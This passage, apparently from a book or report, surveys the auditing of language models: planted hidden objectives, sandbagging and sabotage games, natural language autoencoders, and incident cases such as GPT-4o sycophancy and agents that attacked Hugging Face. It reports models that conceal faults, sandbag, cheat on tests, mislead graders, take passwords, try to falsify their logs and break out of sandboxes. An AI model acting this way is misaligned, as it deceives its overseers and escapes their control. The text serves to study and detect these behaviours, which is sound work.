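| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty model. Heat maps and concept scores lowered its rating to 3, the middle of the scale, and influence rankings made people as doubtful about the sound model as about the faulty one. With a warning, only concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating to 2.

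Heat maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues scored how similar each map was to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On the same tagged pictures, the simplest kind of heat map scored 0.71 for the faulty dog-breed model and 0.76 for the sound one, which gave slightly more reason to suspect the sound model. Three more elaborate kinds of map gave the faulty model the higher score, but by no more than 0.07.

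*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favorable to some of these methods. It proposes a way to measure how well any kind of explanation can reveal a cue that nobody knows about in advance. But a person can miss information that an explanation contains, so a good score would not overturn the results of the user study.

### The model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind test on a language model, which they called an auditing game. The target was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it got its fault. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a person. Marks's team first trained the target on documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed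 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others could do harm, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The team then trained the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

The model therefore had dozens of odd habits with a single cause, its tendency to do what it had learned reward models score highly. Auditors had to find that cause. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams did.

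This is a much better result than the one for heat maps, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier success at this task relied crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented documents. Auditors may not have that access.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents that could play it repeatedly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for text that revealed the fault. This kind of search would find nothing for a network that recognises cows by the grass, because no document in its training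 data describes the mistake.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

A test on one model with one fault cannot show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some models by training them on example conversations that showed it, and in others by training them on 40,000 invented documents that described it.

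Many of the models at first revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. The milder method used examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised answers that did. The researchers made 56 models, one for each combination of the fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted one. It made 16 attempts on every model with each tool.

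Three of the tools use unusual prompts. The investigator can have the target continue plain text outside any conversation, write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or continue a reply that the investigator has started. In the assisted versions, another language model writes many varied prompts for the investigator and collects the results.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
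| Continuing a text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Chosen first words, assisted | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations already collected by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Amplifying a direction for honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools, then, did not use the model's internals. Tools that did use them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and only mildly trained to hide the planted fault. On models trained more strongly not to admit the fault, these tools lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group.

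Allowing the investigator ten guesses makes success easier. The planted behaviours include flattery and giving way to users who are wrong, and an investigator might guess either without evidence. The comparison between tools is still fair, because the investigator had ten guesses with each tool. But even a successful list could contain nine wrong guesses, and AuditBench doesn't measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model, because all 56 of its models have a planted fault.

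### Why a good tool may not help its user

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal useful evidence when they tested it alone and still fail to improve the investigator's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

One explanation is that the investigator used the tools too little or badly. It didn't use unassisted text continuation at all in two thirds of the attempts where that tool was available. When it could choose the first words of a reply, it often picked words that the target would probably have written anyway.

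A tool can also distract an investigator from a better approach. Investigators that read the summaries of Petri's conversations then questioned the target about a third as often as those without them. The investigator with no extra tool succeeded in 60 of 64 attempts to identify the models that withhold information from users who might harm animals, but with Petri's conversations it succeeded in only 37. Amplifying the honesty direction had a similar effect, because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed up on these.

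Recognising the right hypothesis is easier than thinking of it. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produces only the answers the tests check for. A sparse autoencoder found latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These are a strong hint to someone who already knows the planted behaviour, but the investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code.

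Sometimes the tool did help substantially. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to particular laws. On a model from the easiest group, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts without an extra tool and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's latents for AI governance helped the investigator choose what to ask about. Two of the assisted prompting tools led to 15 successes each.

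These results may depend as much on the investigator as on the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might get more out of the same evidence. How a tool was presented to the agent mattered as much as the tool itself, though Sheshadri and colleagues think presentation may matter less as agents improve. A bigger problem is that no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and strongly trained to hide the behaviour.

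### When some of the models are sound

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run largely by the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test, and a model that does it could hide a dangerous skill from its developers. One team prepared five models, two that were sandbagging and three that were not, and the other team had to tell them apart.

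In the first phase, the searching team spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, varying the prompts and testing the models' activations for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that weren't sandbagging. In the second phase, the team could also train the models, and it classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

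After training on a single correct answer from the test, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. The scores of sound models sometimes rose as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may therefore not need to detect sandbagging, because the same training removes it. However, these models performed badly unless a password was present, and Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to restore than ones that sandbag without having been trained to.

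Auditors did much better when the models had not been trained to hide their faults. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate in either game, but the contrast suggests that concealment makes faults much harder to find.

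### Planted hints and written reasoning

The easiest way to find out why a model gave an answer is to read its written reasoning, if it produces any. If this reasoning always included what influenced the answer, inspectors would have much less need to examine activations.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer, researchers give the model the same question with and without a hint. If the answer changes, the hint influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 as reasons not to always rely on a model's own account.

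In a small example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after instructions that included a formula rewarding even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Small changes to the prompt altered the effect, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the service that Anthropic's customers use. The example shows that such an omission can happen but doesn't establish how often.

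In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculation whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An attribution graph suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied mainly on its own result. Its response was correct but gave the user a misleading impression of where the number came from.

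### Tools that describe activations in words

If a model's own account can leave out a cause, perhaps another model can describe the activations directly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does this with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation list h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the list. Training lowers the average of

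‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

so the description has to carry enough information to recover the activations. Because the verbalizer writes words, gradient descent cannot simply work backwards through the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, with a higher reward for a smaller error. Their NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

A description is easier to read than a list of latents, and researchers can also use it for interventions. In one example, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit" before the second line began. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. At a high enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and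 most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some of the lines were odd.

In the auditing game with the invented Oxford paper, an agent with an NLA found the hidden cause in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate under 3% without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. This is an advance, because earlier successes had needed the training data, but more than five in six attempts still failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was justified because the old scheme undervalued such evidence, but it probably favours tools like theirs.

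Plain text search worked well when agents searched the right text. Agents that could search only the target's initial training text, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of its training data. The agents with all the data mostly searched the later training stages, where they expected to find the cause of bad behaviour. The NLA did not improve the results of agents that already had the right text.

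### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked NLA descriptions against the text the model had been reading and found false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. Broad statements about the subject were more reliable than details. For example, an NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records falsely stated that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty.

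The training objective can reward such a claim. Suppose the description "Korean historical records" gives a reconstruction error of 0.4. Adding the title of the annals might lower the error to 0.3, because it moves the rebuilt activations closer to those for Korean court history. The verbalizer then gets a higher reward for the false statement. The researchers' own check fits this explanation, since deleting false claims related to the subject damaged the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Deleting true claims did the most damage, but the differences were too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true.

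*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures the same weakness. In one test, a model had to choose between the true description of an activation and a description of a different activation. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons, drawn from 40 conversations. In the next test, the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four false claims. The model chose correctly only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A description can be good enough to distinguish its activation from others and still be unreliable about what the activation contains, a distinction that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes in its title.

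Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train the reconstructor to predict the whole range of activations that a description allows. An ordinary reconstructor gives one best guess, and squared error cannot distinguish some very different situations. If an activation is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1. Both numbers are the same if the activation is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2 with equal probability, so a description that fits the first case earns the same reward as one that fits the second. In three families of open models, predicting the whole range limited the growth of false claims while keeping the gains in usefulness.

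Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy. In a short final stage of training, a language model checked the claims and rewarded true ones, which improved accuracy substantially. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions avoided false statements by becoming too vague to be useful.

They also tested whether NLAs could detect a hint's influence. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, and then one in which it marked a wrong option. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the square to see if the answer changed. A judge then read the NLA's description of the activations at the square and decided whether the square had misled the model. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes to the method raised them much.

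The reason may be that the judge had to answer a counterfactual question, the top rung of Pearl's ladder, about what Qwen would have done without the square. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about that. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An inspector who wants to know whether a hint mattered should, if possible, remove it and run the model again.

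### Are planted faults like the ones that arise unprompted?

Success in a blind test is evidence about real audits only if planted faults are similar to unintended ones. Planted faults may be easier to find, because researchers usually add them in a short round of training on a single subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out.

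The planting method can also give a model a verbal account of its own fault. In AuditBench, models trained on documents describing their behaviour were the easiest to audit, and the best tool for them had them continue a text, which is how they had learned the behaviour. The target with the invented Oxford paper also had such an account, and NLA descriptions sometimes named the paper. A model that learns an ordinary shortcut has no such account. For example, the mail filter has no internal text about confusing night-time messages with junk, so an NLA could at most reveal that the filter represents the hour.

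In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find. Someone trained the AuditBench models to hide their behaviour, whereas a shortcut goes unnoticed without any such training. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to sandbag does not need to reason about it, so its written reasoning will not reveal the sandbagging. A model that worked out for itself that it should sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning, or might resist the auditors more cleverly. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which kind of training best imitates how hard future models will be to audit, and recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways.

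A few faults that nobody planted offer a partial check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. In one such conversation, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but not the replies, and they then found such examples in the data. The model had apparently learned to look for faint signs of a user's native language, a rule that fitted those examples but was wrong for other users.

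This success is persuasive because the training data confirmed it, but other cases cannot be checked this way. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, after being told not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. According to NLA descriptions, the line was meant to mislead whoever was grading the work. That may be right, but there is no record of what the model was trying to do, and a false statement about its aims would be much harder to catch than an invented book title. A few published successes also do not show how many of the tool's suggestions were unhelpful.

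### Full reverse engineering or useful tools?

These tests reflect a dispute about what interpretability research is for. Some researchers hope to reverse-engineer networks completely or almost completely. Cammarata's idea that each explained neuron makes its neighbours easier to explain is part of this ambitious approach. Others would judge a tool only by whether it beats simpler checks at a practical task. Google DeepMind's team applied that standard when it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they performed worse than linear probes.

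AuditBench supports the practical side, since varied prompts found more faults than any tool that looked inside the models. A result from Bazzani and Mossing also supports it. Qwen3-8B guessed an essay writer's native language better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, so the NLA seems to have brought out hidden knowledge. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the essay. Giving the text to a more capable model might sometimes be a better use of time than reading activations.

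Researchers who want a complete account of a network can reply that tests with planted faults favour tools for finding the kinds of fault that people think to plant. Prompts reveal a harmful rule only if one of them happens to trigger it, while a complete account would show the rule in advance. This is a good reason to want such an account, but it doesn't make one more feasible. There are thousands of competing explanations for a six-neuron network, which is a reason to doubt that "complete" has a clear meaning.

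NLAs show that a tool can help find faults without explaining how a model works. They were useful in an audit, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that an NLA is itself a black box and gives no insight into the algorithms a model uses. That limitation may not matter to someone who wants to catch misbehaviour before a release, but it will matter to someone who wants to rule it out.

Lee and colleagues set a standard that could apply to both kinds of work. A claim about a model's insides should be open to disproof, hold up when others repeat the test on different inputs, and predict failures that nobody has yet seen. They imagine a translation model trained on examples in which all the doctors are men and no other men appear. A neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine form in Spanish could represent either "doctor" or "male". Sentences like those in training can't show which,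 but a sentence about a man who is not a doctor can. If the neuron is active there too, the claim that it detects doctors is wrong, and so is the charge of bias based on that claim.

This seems a fairer test of reverse engineering than a comparison with prompting tools, which are bound to do better as long as reverse engineering has explained only small parts of a model.

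## Case reports from medicine, chatbots and AI agents

Researchers who plant a fault in a model can check any explanation of it against what they did. When a model has a fault that nobody planted, people have to work out the cause from whatever evidence they have, such as the training data, records of use, the model's written reasoning or its activations. In the best-known cases, surprisingly little of the evidence has come from activations.

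### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

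The rule was true of the patients in the data. Rich Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often went to hospital sooner, and that doctors considered them at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. This care lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Some invented figures show why the rule was dangerous.

| Patients with pneumonia | Deaths with the care they usually get | Deaths if sent home |
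|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 25% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 12% |

The training data contain only the first column of deaths, because hospitals did not send patients with asthma home. A model trained on these data ranks patients with asthma as lower risk, so a hospital that followed it would send them home first. Among 1,000 of these patients, deaths would rise from 50 to 250. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* also explains, without giving figures, that patients with asthma are at lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively.

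As with the mail filter, testing on held-back data or adding more data from the same source would not have exposed the problem. But the filter's rule failed because of a change elsewhere, whereas a hospital that acted on the asthma rule would itself remove the treatment that made the rule true.

The researchers found the rule in the readable model, not in a neural network. Caruana argues that a network trained on the same data had "probably" learned it too. They could have tried to remove the rule from the network, but could not know what other bad patterns it had learned. They decided the network was too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler but slightly less accurate method.

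Later work supports their caution. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana describes a newer kind of readable model that also learned to associate a history of chest pain, heart disease or an obstructed airway with lower risk. He points out that this model is correct for a health insurer and needs repair only before someone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, so the asthma rule is also correct for that purpose. To identify the fault, an inspector would therefore need to know how the hospital planned to use the predictions, even with a perfect account of the network's internals.

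### X-rays from two collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many papers reported that neural networks could detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. Images from COVID-19 patients were scarce, and researchers often combined a collection that contained only such patients with one of people without the disease. A model trained on this data can get the right answers by recognising which collection an image belongs to, without learning anything about the disease. Joseph Janizek, who investigated these models, calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

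Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 X-rays of ill people from one hospital and 1,000 of healthy people from another. A model that learns only to recognise the hospital will classify every image correctly, including those held back from training. If the second hospital then uses the model, and half of the people it X-rays are ill, the model will label all of them healthy and be right half the time.

Unlike the pictures of cows and camels, these X-rays include no exceptions that developers could give more weight to, so the developers would have to collect X-rays of ill and healthy people from the same hospital.

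DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether networks had learned such shortcuts. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they designed a model typical of those in dozens of studies and varied it slightly to allow for chance differences that can arise in training. The hundreds of models they audited did worse on X-rays from new datasets.

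The drop in performance suggested a problem but did not establish its cause, because a network that had learned real signs of disease might also do worse on images from unfamiliar machines. The researchers therefore used explainable-AI techniques, which aim to identify what a model's answer depends on. They concluded that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease.

Explanations of the networks themselves contributed to this diagnosis, whereas heat maps in the user study by Adebayo and colleagues did little to help people notice a misleading cue. Explanations are more useful to someone who knows that there is a problem and roughly where to look. DeGrave and colleagues suspected a shortcut from the start and had already seen performance fall on new data.

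The practical harm was probably small. Imaging Technology News reported evidence that multiple hospitals had deployed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, mainly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed the release of an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

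OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to the reward, which combined several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

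Two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. For example, an honest answer might score 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much each signal counts.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 85% | 15% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
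| 70% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If two changes each shift 15 percentage points of weight to the users' ratings, developers who test them separately will find that the honest answer still scores higher. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, and training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But that trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the reward, so it was likely to miss the same problem. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

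The account mentions no inspection of the model's activations before or after the release. Testing the model with prompts designed to reveal flattery would probably have been an easier safeguard than using an interpretability tool, and OpenAI said it would add such tests to its release process.

The explanation is plausible but not firmly established. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, it described a combination of changes. It could have separated the effects of the three changes it named by training a version of the model for every combination of them, eight in all, but it reported no such experiment.

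### Where the goblins came from

A less harmful case has a better-documented cause. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and the company checked it for verbal habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming at first, but by GPT-5.4 it had become much more noticeable.

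The first clue came from usage data. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it.

The instructions for the personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To find the rest, OpenAI compared answers from the model's training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

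OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins became more common there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. As with the models that learned to give bad advice about cars, a habit from one narrow kind of training had spread to other responses. This may have happened because developers reuse a model's answers as examples in later training. A search of those examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

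This is good evidence about the reward because the comparison held the task constant. It would be stronger if OpenAI had also reported how often goblins appeared in a model trained without the reward or the affected examples. OpenAI did remove both, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company instructed it in writing to suppress the habit in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

The published investigation used word counts, reward scores and text searches, and does not mention activations. These methods suited the fault unusually well because a program can count the word "goblin". Counting cases in which a model was slightly too willing to agree with someone would be much harder. An outsider couldn't have repeated the investigation, since it required OpenAI's usage records, rewards and training data.

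### What agents wrote about their reasons

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents from OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while taking a cybersecurity test. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

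The agents' behaviour would have been puzzling without that reasoning. They quickly found a way to work out the test's answers, but for days they kept looking for ways to cheat. Their reasoning showed that they had read a paper about the test and were trying to get round an automatic scorer that they believed would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using a scorer that checked how answers were obtained.

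The investigators had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 of the test-takers that joined the attack in its busiest hour. A test-taker could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
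| To explore whatever was available | 44 |
| To carry out a task assigned by another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| To help the other agents | 21 |

The figure of 97 makes the motive look more uniform than it was. When the labelling agent had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. They had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. About 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.

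Experiments with planted hints have found that models do not always write down what influenced them. In this case, though, the agents wrote openly about cheating and often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Many also aimed to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of a way to do so. Altering their written reasoning did not seem to be a goal. This makes it less likely that they were writing for an audience, but it does not show that the reasons they gave caused their actions.

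A direct test would have been to tell new copies of the agents how the scorer worked and see whether they still joined. The investigators could not run this test for about 95% of the agents, because they had no access to the model behind them. They knew what the agents had written and done, but could not determine how different information would have changed their behavior.

The investigators also did not identify the learned rule behind the behaviour. A rule such as "get a passing score by any means" would fit the cheating, but it would not explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this, but the investigation did not cover the cause in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause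 investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

### Internal evidence before a release

Developers also look for faults before releasing a model, and publish some of the results in a system card, which describes the model's tests and known risks. Anthropic's system cards report experiments that alter a model's activations. The most important use of these experiments so far may be to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

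Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In the main behavioural tests, fewer than 1% of the model's transcripts mentioned being tested, according to the website allthings.how. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with recognising a test, deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in earlier models, so the low rate of mentions was less reassuring than it seemed. Anthropic said the finding needed further work, and released the model without fully resolving it.

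A model might never deceive anyone when it suspects a test, but do so 4% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluations, the measured deception rate will be 0.4%. In ordinary use, where the model has little reason for suspicion, the rate could be ten times as high. The intervention gives developers a reason to distrust a low measured rate, but it does not reveal the true rate for Opus 4.7, because a model with some of its representations suppressed is in an unusual state.

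Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the output of Mythos 5.2 and the related Fable 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The company also tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The drop may reflect a real improvement, but part of it could also come from the model recognising more tests.

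Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Help Net Security lists interpretability research as one of the company's four kinds of evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and unnoticed faults. They concern its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the processes used for the current models, and its assessment of those models. Evidence from inside the models can inform that assessment but is not a separate argument. One stated limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

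Outside events seem to have affected Anthropic's rating of alignment risk more than anything found in activations did. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimate from very low to low, and attributed the change to uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, kept its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm at low.

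Critics argue that such conclusions can be too confident. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review of another 2026 model, calls the card thorough and honest about its limits. It objects that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down, that the card underestimates test awareness, and that the AI evaluators are mostly from the same family as the model. Evaluators that share assumptions could agree and still be wrong. The review does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

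### Which failures become cases

Published cases can't show how common learned faults are, because someone has to notice a failure before anyone can investigate it. People quickly notice when a chatbot praises bad ideas or keeps mentioning goblins, but a model that slightly underestimates the risk for one group of patients may never produce an answer that looks strange.

These cases also give a misleading picture of how useful internal evidence could be. Developers traced the flattery and the goblins without examining activations, but both faults were conspicuous enough to find in ordinary conversations. The cases show that simpler methods are often enough for visible failures. They are much weaker evidence about hidden ones, because faults that only internal inspection could reveal would be missing from the record wherever nobody inspected the model.

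The developer usually controls the evidence as well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but outsiders cannot check the company's judgement without the missing information.

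The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was more independent. They took no payment from OpenAI, though it let them use its model for free in the analysis, and they got more data when they asked for it. But OpenAI set the dates under investigation, agreed the seven questions in advance and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. One of the noted removals concerned how the main model had been trained, which anyone looking for the origin of its behaviour would need to know.
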